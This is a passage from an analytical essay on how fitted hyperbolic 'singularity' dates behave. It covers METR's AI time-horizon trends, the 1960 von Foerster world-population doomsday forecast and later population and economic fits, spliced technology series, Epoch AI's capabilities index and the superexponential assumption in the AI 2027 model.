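The hyperbola with q = 1 failed. Of the other curves, q = 3 came closest for both models, and the exponential was too low for Opus 4.6 by a factor of two. The correction had removed the evidence for a hyperbola, but it hadn't shown that growth would stay exponential at the fitted rate. The later results don't establish a hyperbola either. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 covers all three remaining curves, and the exponential comes closest for Opus 4.6 if we use the 7.2 hours from private tasks alone. The measurements also aren't fully comparable, because METR had changed its tasks by the time it measured Opus 4.6. METR (2026) acknowledged that the new suite slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

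### Many shapes fit the same data

The critic fitted two more curves to the same horizons. A double exponential looked almost identical to the exponential and had a very similar total error, but predicted much faster growth. An S-shaped curve looked equally good and had a lower total error, as expected with more parameters, but predicted much slower growth. The critic considered an exponential reasonable for short-term forecasts but advised extreme caution with longer ones, because nobody understands the underlying mechanism well enough.

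Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted the horizons of their 11 frontier models poorly, while an exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.96). They chose not to fit curves with more parameters because of the risk of overfitting. That was sensible with so few models, but it is not evidence that the true curve has only two parameters.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) forecast the opposite, a plateau in the near future, using an S-shaped model that had a lower error than METR's exponential. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is not rigorous, because its model has more parameters. It also notes that the two curves minimise different measures of error. This mismatch favours the S-shaped curve, just as the same kind of mismatch had favoured the hyperbola on LessWrong.

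*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the rival shapes on an equal footing. It models the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system together, then compares four paths for ability over time. One makes time horizons grow exponentially, two allow faster growth and one levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ:

| Path | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | Average forecast for a 125-year horizon |
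|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The same analysis included a model with a finite-time singularity. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and revises it using the data. Here the distribution for the singularity date barely changed, which is the Bayesian equivalent of a search with no interior optimum. The data neither supported a singularity nor ruled one out, so any date the analyst reported would have come from the starting assumption.

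Kwa objected that the analysis omitted METR's older models, back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the full series best. With the older models added, the four shapes still fit about equally well, but the data showed a bend that none of the smooth curves followed well. In a comment, Korenblit fitted a trend with one sudden change of slope, in early 2024, after which it was more than seven times as steep.

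An important alternative to a hyperbola is an exponential whose growth rate rises once and then stays constant, perhaps because of a new training method. If we fit a hyperbola to such data, we would mistake the single increase for continuous acceleration, project more of it, and get a false singularity date, as we can with a sum of exponentials. A few more years of data after the change would help distinguish the two explanations, but more data from before it would not.

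### A date from five series

Cam Pedersen's partly satirical blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (February 2026) gives a singularity date in 2034, specified to the millisecond, with a countdown. Pedersen used five series: scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test for language models; the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys; the intervals between major model releases; the number of AI papers per year on "emergent" behaviour; and the share of code written by the assistant Copilot. He scaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted k/(T − t) + c, with the same singularity date T for all five but a separate k and c for each.

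In the combined fit, the best T was always the latest date searched. Pedersen explains that as T moves later, k and c can adjust so that the hyperbola becomes a straight line, which fits noisy data well enough. He then searched each series separately. Only the count of papers had a best date inside the search range, so it alone determined the result. Without it, the best date returns to the end of the range. Pedersen later corrected three MMLU scores that a reader had pointed out were wrong, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

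Testing for an interior optimum was an improvement on averaging five dates that the data didn't support. But the curves in this family approach a straight line as T becomes more distant, so an interior optimum shows only that a series curves upwards, and an exponential would pass the test too. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years might have values of 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 2 and 4. The hyperbola 24/(8 − t) − 2 passes through all three points and stays within about 1% of the exponential between them, but it becomes infinite in year 8, when the exponential has reached 16. Pedersen had ruled out exponentials in advance, and so never compared the paper count with the most obvious alternative.

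He took logarithms of tokens per dollar, which span five orders of magnitude, to stop one cheap model from dominating the fit. But the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so a linear trend in that series means steady exponential growth. This undercuts his conclusion that the technology is improving linearly while only human attention accelerates. Taking logarithms would also weaken the curvature of a true hyperbola. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code can't exceed 100%, so neither can follow a hyperbola to infinity, and MMLU scores were already close to that ceiling. The Copilot series had two data points, which a curve with two free parameters fits perfectly for any T.

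Pedersen admits most of these weaknesses and doesn't expect infinitely many papers. He interprets T as the time when the trend must break, either because something new happens or because interest levels off. This interpretation still works only if the paper count is hyperbolic, since an exponential has no date by which it must break.

### When a fitted date deserves attention

Neither of these fits meets all the conditions that would make its date informative. One condition is a mechanism, which should determine the form of the curve before fitting. Kremer's assumptions about people and ideas imply a growth exponent between 5/3 and 2 for the cases he considers most relevant, and so a q between 1 and 1.5. A fit that needed q = 40 would be evidence against those assumptions. In the LessWrong fit, only an analogy guided the choice of q, and that choice determined the date.

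The data also have to cover a wide range of levels. With p = 1.1, a tenfold rise in level increases the growth rate by only 26%, which ordinary noise can hide, while a thousandfold rise doubles it. A series that covers centuries can still have too narrow a range if the level hardly grows. If a one-off change of rate can explain the acceleration, the range that matters is the range within each period, before and after the change.

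The measure must be able to grow without limit, which rules out percentages. Converting percentages to an unbounded scale is not enough. Ord's measure, the number of tasks per failure, may blow up only because a test has become too easy. An analyst needs a reason to care about the chosen scale apart from the shape of its curve.

A meaningful singularity date should also stay roughly the same as new data arrive. For the quantity that doubles every two years, fitting the same hyperbola to the latest four years of data always puts the singularity four years ahead, so the date moves a year later each time the fit is repeated a year on. Published dates rarely come with earlier estimates, but anyone with the original series can reconstruct them by refitting the curve to the data available at earlier times.

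Finally, the hyperbola has to predict later data better than competing models do, over a period when their predictions differ by more than the measurement error. For time horizons, the predictions had not yet diverged enough in the first months after the fit. By August 2026, the hyperbola with q = 3 implied a horizon of about 230 hours and the raw-value exponential about 14, a sixteenfold gap that is far larger than METR's usual uncertainty of about a factor of two in each direction. But a suite with no tasks over 30 hours can't measure a 230-hour horizon, so testing the hyperbola would require much longer tasks and people to complete them for comparison.

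## World population and economic output

The best-known fitted singularity date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (Science, 1960) that world population would become infinite that day. A month before it, about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna. The forecast is still worth studying because it met most of the conditions in the previous section. It had a mechanism, its measure had no built-in ceiling, and its predictions held up for about thirty years.

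### The 1960 forecast

Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that the human population might grow faster as it gets larger, because people can communicate and a larger population may be better at forming coalitions against hunger, disease and other hazards. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, stop increasing in number once they crowd one another. Von Foerster's group tried the formula g = aN^(1/k) for the growth rate, where N is population and a and k are constants. This is the power law from the third section with p = 1 + 1/k, and its solution is a hyperbola with q = k.

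To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. Their least-squares fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was 7%. They put the uncertainty at 5.5 years either way for the date and 0.009 for the exponent. An exponent of 0.99 means that p is 2.01, almost exactly the value that Kremer later derived from his assumptions about people and ideas. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, also has population growing in proportion to its own square.

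According to the formula, each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before the singularity. With y years left, the population N is proportional to 1/y^0.99, so it doubles by the time y/2^(1/0.99), or 0.497y, years remain, which takes 0.503y years. At the current growth rate, without acceleration, doubling would take 0.70y years. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling should have taken 34 years and the one after it 17.

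The predicted date also seemed stable. The paper claims that, using the formula and the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, the prediction required extrapolating only 4% beyond the period the data covered.

It isn't clear how seriously von Foerster and his colleagues meant their forecast. The day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't expect an infinite population. The paper's subtitle also makes the forecast conditional: population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". But the historian MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster kept presenting the forecast as serious, and answered his critics in Science with spirited defences of the article.

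### Thirty good years

The table compares the formula with actual population and with an exponential that starts at 3 billion in 1960 and grows 1.8% a year, about the rate of the 1950s. All figures are in billions.

| Year | Actual population | 1960 formula | Growth of 1.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
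| 2010 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 26.6 | 8.8 |
| November 2026 | 8.3 | infinite | 10.0 |

For a while, the formula predicted population better than demographers did. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall as saying that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later progress reports in Science: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In the table, actual population in 1987 is 7% above the formula's prediction, which is consistent with the second title.

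Population dropped below the curve in the 1990s. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that it was still above the curve in 1994. MacEachern dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993, according to Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). Population was so close to the curve then that a small difference in the data could explain the disagreement.

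The growth rate had fallen behind the formula's much earlier. From 1960 to 1974, population grew 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% in the formula. From 1974 to 1987, population grew 1.7% a year and the formula 2.1%, and from 1987 to 2000 the figures were 1.5% and 3.0%. Population was far enough ahead of the formula by 1974 that people who compared only the levels would have missed the slowdown, but they could have noticed it in the 1980s by comparing growth rates.

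The thirty good years are also weak evidence for a hyperbola, because an ordinary exponential fits them just as well. In the table, the exponential is closer to the actual population in every row, partly because it starts from the right level. If we raise the formula by 7% so that it also starts at 3 billion, it gives 3.8 billion for 1974 and 5.0 billion for 1987, which is about as accurate as the exponential. But for 2000 it gives 7.4 billion, which is 1.3 billion too many, while the exponential is almost exactly right. With this adjustment, the two curves fit the data about equally well until the late 1980s, and after that the exponential fits better.

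A long run of accurate predictions therefore doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Early predictions mostly test whether the forecaster has the current growth rate right, but the singularity depends on acceleration that comes much later. The formula predicted that about two thirds of the growth between 1960 and 2020 would come in the last ten years. The first doubling after 1960 took 39 years, only five more than predicted. The formula predicted 17 years for the second, but population rose by only 38% in the 27 years after 1999.

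The forecast fails even allowing for its stated uncertainty. If we move the singularity 5.5 years later, to 2032, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

### Why population growth slowed

The population growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the boom came from fewer deaths, especially among children, not from more births. Falling death rates can't speed up growth forever, because the death rate can't go below zero. In the early 1960s, births were roughly 3.5% of the population a year. If the birth rate had stayed there and deaths had stopped completely, population would have grown exponentially at 3.5% a year. The formula's growth rate passes that level in 1998.

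Higher birth rates would only have postponed the failure. If a quarter of the population were women of childbearing age and each had a baby every year, growth would be at most about 25% a year, a rate the formula passes in late 2022. The formula therefore had to fail before the date it predicts for the singularity, however much food there was and however well people cooperated.

The global birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Popular Science gives several reasons, including contraception, women's education and the move to cities, where children cost money instead of helping on the farm. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that growth had peaked in the early 1960s, before anybody could have known it, and that von Foerster had described the pattern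 correctly just as it stopped holding.

Kremer's blow-up depends on better technology increasing population, and that link had broken. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this is why the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity. The 1960 formula could not have predicted the change because it related growth only to population, not to income, education or parents' choices.

SciTechDaily suggests that the world halved its birth rate, as von Foerster's paper recommended. If so, the forecast failed because people acted on the warning, or at least in line with it. Spears doubts that panic over population had much to do with it, and thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies the panic encouraged. A fair defence of the paper is that its forecast was conditional and the condition stopped holding, but this makes the date much less informative.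 Any extrapolated curve gives the right answer if the world keeps following it, and readers wanted to know whether it would.

### Later fits, later dates

Other researchers fitted hyperbolas with different singularity dates. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted world population from year 0 to 1998. When they let all the constants vary, the best fit had a date of 2078 and a q of about 1.9. They also tried fixing the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, which gave q values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, according to Yakovenko (2025) in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Johansen and Sornette warn that many combinations of date and q fit almost equally well.

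A hyperbola's growth rate is q/(T − t), so when population grows 2% a year, the singularity at T is 50q years away, and each extra 0.1 in q moves it five years later. Only the older data can determine q, and they are the least reliable. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* finds a reasonable fit to population data even with a singularity around 2100 and a q of 1.17. The 5.5-year margin in the 1960 paper was therefore far too narrow.

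To get a more precise date, Johansen and Sornette added oscillations that speed up as the curve approaches T. They estimated 2052, give or take ten years, from both population and economic data. They admit that an extra constant is bound to improve a fit, so confidence in the narrower range depends on confidence that the oscillations are real.

The agreement between population and the economy is also weaker than it looks, because the two series could share a singularity date in Johansen and Sornette's fits without following the same law. Johansen and Sornette fitted their hyperbola to the logarithm of world output and of share prices, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. If the logarithm of output follows a hyperbola, output itself grows far faster than a hyperbola. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted output directly, from the year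 700 to 2018, and found an exponent q near 2, compared with 1 for population. One way to get that result is for population and output per person both to grow as 1/(T − t).

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy tried to allow for historical accidents. In his model, random events raise or lower world output, and growth continues from the new level, so a lucky century also leads to faster growth in the next. Fitted to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, the model gives a range of dates when output would become infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman took this result as a reason to doubt that steady growth is the natural state of the world economy, though he didn't take infinite output literally.

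We can check whether such dates are stable by calculating the date each period's growth rate implies. For a hyperbola with q = 1 and growth rate g, the singularity is 1/g years away. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette, which would put the singularity in 2018. Growth since 2022 has been about 0.9% a year, which would put it around 2137. For output with q = 2, growth of about 5% a year in the 1960s implies a date around 2005, and growth of about 3% today implies one in the 2090s. In both cases, the implied singularity is more years away now than it was then.

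### One curve or several

Growth may still have been hyperbolic before the recent slowdown. Using data from one million BCE to 1990, Kremer found that the population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population size until the late twentieth century. He also used a test that didn't depend on fitting a curve. It compared five regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had better technology when Europeans reached the others. They broadly did, and the population of Flinders Island had died out. This is useful evidence that population affects technology, but five regions is a small sample, and the Old World had other advantages, such as animals suitable for farming.

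It is less clear that growth followed one smooth curve. Yakovenko needed several curves to fit population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. It then accelerated gradually along a path that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year quadrupled, and from then until 2000 population followed a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, used a different method and also dated the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700.

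If Yakovenko is right, the predicted singularity date has shifted over time. An adviser to Elizabeth I who extrapolated Yakovenko's pre-1700 curve would have predicted 3130, about 1,100 years later than the date in the 1960 paper. According to the 1960 paper, such an adviser's prediction would have been off by no more than 110 years.

The two papers differ partly because estimates of early population have changed. The 1960 formula gives 95 million people for year 0, whereas Johansen and Sornette put the number at about 300 million. An error that large at just one of the 24 data points would have at least doubled the formula's typical error of 7%, so von Foerster's sources must have given a much lower figure. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that early data are too unreliable to show smooth acceleration over thousands of years. World output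 is even less certain than population because nobody measured it before modern times. Researchers estimate it largely from population and assumptions about income per person, so a hyperbola in early output is not independent evidence for a hyperbola in population.

Robin Hanson, who supplied Johansen and Sornette with their output data, had described such figures without a singularity. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided two million years of world output into three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and each period's growth rate was about a hundred times that of the one before. As the second section showed, a sum of exponentials can look hyperbolic near a changeover. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that another such period might begin within a century, with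 output doubling in days.

Hanson's account is closer to a hyperbola than it seems. If the growth rate rises 100-fold whenever output rises 300-fold, then on average growth follows the power law with p at about 1.8, well above the threshold for a blow-up. Each mode would also last about a hundredth as long as the previous one. An endless sequence of modes would therefore fit into a finite time, as in the chains of technologies described earlier, so Hanson's model avoids a singularity only if the sequence stops.

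The two accounts differ most about the present. If growth follows a smooth hyperbola, it should be speeding up now, so sixty years without acceleration count against that model. In Hanson's account, growth comes in modes, so a long period at a steady rate is normal and is little help in predicting the next jump. His account is therefore consistent with the failure of the 1960 forecast, but it is also harder to test. With only two past changeovers as evidence, any estimate of when a third will come is mostly guesswork.

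Birchenall also argues that extrapolating from any one period can mislead. He calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Yakovenko's observer before 1700 would have made the opposite mistake, expecting far too few people. Birchenall thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster treated the conditions of his own time as permanent.

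### Reading the date as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette write that singularities in nature are idealisations which "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", so they don't expect an infinite population. Similarly, some property of a material becomes infinite in theory at a critical temperature, but in a real sample it only reaches a high, rounded peak. They suggest that the transition had already begun by 1970, when population growth peaked. That was about 80 years before their projected singularity, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

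Part of this claim is certain to be true and therefore uninformative, since population can't become infinite and any hyperbola has to break before T. Testing the claim requires knowing what will change, in which direction, and how close to T. Johansen and Sornette's margin is wide enough to include a change in 1970 or in 2050, and the new regime could bring decline, a plateau or a different kind of growth.

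Two other authors were more specific, and their predictions did badly. The physicist Sergei Kapitza assumed that the yearly increase in population would peak at T and that population would then level off. According to Yakovenko, Kapitza predicted in 1996 that the peak would come around 2007, then changed the date to 2000 after the increase had already begun to fall. Yakovenko himself assumes that population peaks at T. His formula is

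N = C/√((T − t)² + w²)

where w is 32 years. Far from T, this is almost the same as the plain hyperbola. Near T, it gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062.

World population is already about 8.3 billion, above Yakovenko's maximum. The excess is small, and he warns that he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures. The growth rate is a bigger problem for his model, because population rose about 0.9% a year from 2022 to 2026, while his curve implies 0.6%, falling to zero in 2030. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

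Yakovenko's curve also gets past growth rates wrong. In his formula, the growth rate peaks w years before T, at 1/(2w), which gives a peak of 1.6% in 1998. The actual peak was 2.1%, about thirty years earlier. Yet on a chart of population size, his curve follows the data closely from 1700 to 2023. As with the 1960 formula, a curve can fit population levels well even when its growth rates are badly wrong.

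His more promising idea is that a hyperbola should break at a point set by human lives, since it has no natural timescale of its own. He expects population growth to leave the curve once the time left is comparable to a lifespan. This is similar to the minimum generation time discussed earlier. We can make it more exact by supposing that the break comes when a doubling would take one human generation, about 25 to 30 years. A doubling takes half the time left, so the break should come 50 to 60 years before T. For the 1960 formula, that is between 1967 and 1977, close to when growth peaked.

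The match may be a coincidence. Kenya's population grew by nearly 4% a year around 1980, which would double it in about 18 years, so the world was not near a biological limit when its growth peaked at 2.1%. Parents chose to have fewer children, and the length of a generation doesn't explain why they did so then. Still, this version of the claim predicts a definite period, so it could have turned out wrong.

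In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the change of regime. They found that wages, patents and other products of city life rise with a city's population to roughly the power 1.15. If growth depends on those products, it is hyperbolic, and the city must eventually run out of resources and collapse. A major innovation can prevent the collapse by starting a new cycle of growth, but the new cycle begins with a larger population, so resources run out sooner.

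The innovations therefore have to come faster and faster. With an exponent of 1.15 and other conditions unchanged, each tenfold increase in population takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, infinitely many fit into about 342 years. Innovation postpones the singularity in population, but endless growth would require infinitely many innovations by a fixed date. If each innovation takes some minimum time, growth must slow or collapse before that date.

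In principle, researchers could test this by measuring the intervals between major innovations. Bellina and colleagues found that the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola in two lists covering the history of the universe, life and civilisation, with singularities in 2029 and 2027. They caution that these dates come from treating time as continuous, and that the step-by-step version of their model stays finite at every date. The lists' compilers also chose the milestones in hindsight. People know recent history in much more detail than the distant past, so they tend to include more recent events, which alone can make the intervals shrink towards the present. A fair test would need a rule for what counts as a major innovation, written down before anyone knew when the next ones would arrive.

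## Technology and AI capability trends

Engineers can measure storage, transmission speed and computing power directly, so long technology series don't depend on anyone's choice of historical milestones. Many of them bend upwards on a logarithmic chart. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six such series for data storage, bandwidth and computation speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected exponential growth in all six and could not reject superexponential growth with falling doubling times. Doubling times also fall in a double exponential, so the result is evidence against a constant growth rate but not specifically for hyperbolic growth.

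In 2001, Kurzweil described the growth of computing as double exponential. According to Ord, Kurzweil later preferred the growth law dx/dt = kx ln x over one that raises x to a power above 1, partly because it does not reach infinity in finite time and partly because the factors x and ln x can come from different sources. The second reason is stronger because the equation then needs no fine-tuned exponent.

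### Splicing successive technologies

A series that tracks the best available technology tends to accelerate even if no single technology in it does. If each technology improves exponentially, its progress is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a new technology that starts below the established one can overtake it only if its line is steeper. The growth rate of the series therefore rises at each changeover and never falls.

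In an invented example, relays double in performance every ten years from 1900. Valves, which double every four years, overtake them in 1940, and chips, which double every eighteen months, overtake valves in 1980. By 2000, performance has risen about 170 million-fold. A straight line through the doubling times at the middle of the relay period and the middle of the chip period reaches zero in 2002, which implies a singularity, but chips are still doubling every eighteen months that year.

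A growth curve spliced together from several technologies can still reflect feedback. Engineers may have needed valve computers to design chips, in which case the earlier technology caused the later growth rate. But the spliced curve would bend upward with or without such a link. Acceleration within a single technology would be better evidence of feedback.

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen compares the transmission speeds of successive communication technologies. A courier who takes a month to deliver a 10,000-byte letter transmits 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph transmitted about 3 bits per second, and the first data links between computers, in the 1960s, transmitted 300. By the 2000s, a basic modem reached 60,000 and a long-distance optical fibre reached billions. Heylighen estimates that speeds rose 100 billion-fold in 200 years. He also extrapolates a hyperbolic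 model of innovation to a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as the moment when the web becomes a "global brain" for humanity.

His transmission speeds don't follow a hyperbola, because a hyperbola's doubling time always falls and theirs rises before it falls. If we date the courier to 1807, the telegraph to 1850, the computer link to 1965 and the fibre to 2007, the doubling time is 6.5 years between courier and telegraph, 17 years between telegraph and computer link, and 1.8 years between computer link and fibre. The last figure becomes 5.5 years if the modem represents the present instead of the fibre.

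The starting value of the series is just as flexible. A courier carrying a thousand letters transmits 30 bits per second, ten times the telegraph's rate. Because an optical fibre carries many people's messages at once, the full bag is arguably the fairer comparison. Using it reduces the 200-year gain from 100 billion-fold to 100 million-fold.

Heylighen's figures for travel around the world show a smoother acceleration. The trip took Magellan's ships more than two years, Jules Verne's travellers 80 days, an aeroplane of 1945 two weeks and a supersonic plane less than a day. Speed doubled about every 110 years between Magellan and Verne, every 29 years from Verne to 1945, and every 16 years or less after that. Yet airliners have hardly become faster since the 1960s. The doubling time had been falling for four centuries when progress stopped, so extrapolating even this long, regular acceleration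 would have given the wrong forecast.

### A step or a continuing acceleration?

METR's time horizons cover only a few years, but they show a similar bend. METR's estimates of January 2026 put the doubling time at about 200 days over the whole series from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. (Lowering the latest horizons by 20%, to allow for the error that METR later fixed, would lengthen the 89 days only to about 93.)

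These three doubling times cover overlapping periods that all include the fast growth of 2024 and 2025, so they don't by themselves show that the doubling time keeps falling. We can separate the periods roughly by treating each number as an average up to the end of 2025. The 89-day figure implies 8.2 doublings in 2024 and 2025. The 131-day figure implies 8.4 doublings over three years, which leaves only 0.2 for 2023. The whole series has 12.8 doublings, which leaves 4.4 for the four years before 2023, or one every eleven months.

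On this reading, growth was moderate until 2022, almost stopped in 2023 and then rose to nearly four times its initial rate. The pause may not be real, because METR fits lines to the data instead of averaging growth between the endpoints, and GPT-4's release in March 2023 puts a high value near the start of the period that begins that year. Still, these figures don't look much like steady acceleration.

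Several shapes can approximately produce the 200-day and 89-day averages. The table matches three of them to these averages and shows what each implies for the average since 2023 and for 2026.

| Shape | Average doubling time since 2023 | Doubling time at start of 2026 | Growth during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at the start of 2024 | 120 days | 89 days | 17x |
| Double exponential | 108 days | 57 days | 300x |
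| Hyperbola | 114 days | 26 days | infinite in April |

Of the three shapes, the step comes closest to METR's 131 days, but the step, double exponential and hyperbola differ by only 12 days, too little to choose between them with data from so few AI models. Their forecasts for 2026 differ enormously. After a step, growth is exponential with a larger base, which needn't change again, while the double exponential and the hyperbola both require the acceleration to continue.

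Later measurements have not settled which of the three curves is right, because METR considers its task suite unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025, the hyperbola passes 16 hours in mid-January 2026, the double exponential in early March and the step in late April. All three leave the measurable range within about five months, before they diverge much.

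The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 allows one useful comparison inside the range. For that date, the step gives a horizon of 8.5 hours, the double exponential 12 and the hyperbola 34. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, or 7.2 without the publicly available tasks. This is evidence against that particular hyperbola, but it doesn't show whether the step or the double exponential fits better. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview about AI forecasting, host Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time of recording, described the suite as close to saturation. Testing more models on the same tasks would therefore add little evidence.

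### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after any single test has become too easy. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year instead of 8.

Growth seems to have been steady since the acceleration of 2024. Using data to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If the acceleration had continued, nine more months of data should have raised the estimate. These results fit a one-time increase in the growth rate better than they fit hyperbolic growth.

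Selecting only three models could still suggest acceleration, but a small error in one score could account for all of it. The score was about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose by 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and by 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-5 is less than two points below a straight line between the other two models.

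Korenblit's reanalysis of METR's data also placed a single change of slope in early 2024. The change appears both in an index of many benchmarks and in a measure based mostly on software tasks, which is some evidence that it was real. This agreement is weaker evidence that METR's horizons have grown steadily since then, because steady growth on one scale can be accelerating growth on another.

Ord illustrates this with chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds against a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. It is correct to describe this progress as either linear or exponential. For example, a program that gains 40 Elo points a year multiplies its odds by 1.26 annually.

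Taking a logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove a singularity. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. Choosing between similar measures can change how fast progress looks but not whether it reaches a singularity. Choosing between dissimilar measures can change both, which matters for the best-known forecast of time horizons.

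### The curve in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent within about a year. It was released with models of when an AI system could do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extends the trend in METR's time horizon for an 80% success rate to the level that such a system would need.

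Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, told AXRP that the original model gave a 45% probability to exponential growth in time horizons, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower than exponential. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6, the next 3.24 and so on, and all of them together take

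4(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

So all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In general, if the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, with d < 1, the horizon becomes infinite after t₁/(1 − d).

This rule describes a hyperbola. At the end of each doubling, the horizon is proportional to 1/(40 − t)^6.6, with t in months, and the growth exponent p is 1.15. For comparison, the LessWrong fit to METR's data stopped improving at a q of 40, which corresponds to doublings that shorten by only 1.7% each time.

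The table gives the months until the horizon reaches one work-year (2,000 hours), 100 work-years and infinity. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, and its first doubling takes four months.

| d | p | One work-year | 100 work-years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 1 | 52 | 78 | never |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 49 | 72 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 39 | 51 | 80 |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 33 | 40 | 50 |
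| 0.90 | 1.15 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 1.23 | 23 | 26 | 27 |

The date at which the model reaches infinity is its least reliable result. Changing d from 0.99 to 0.85 moves that date from 33 years away to just over two, while the date for reaching work-year tasks moves from about four years away to two. An ordinary exponential also reaches work-year tasks, a little later, so a forecaster who cares about those tasks doesn't need a model that goes to infinity.

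The value of d also determines how much the horizon required to automate coding affects when that happens. Lifland says people disagree wildly about the required horizon. Filan suggested that on a curve heading to infinity the disagreement hardly matters, because raising the requirement a thousandfold near the asymptote would add only a few seconds. Lifland replied that this depends on how strong the superexponential is. With d = 0.9, going from one work-month to a thousand still takes almost ten months, compared with 40 months on an exponential.

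### An infinity without feedback

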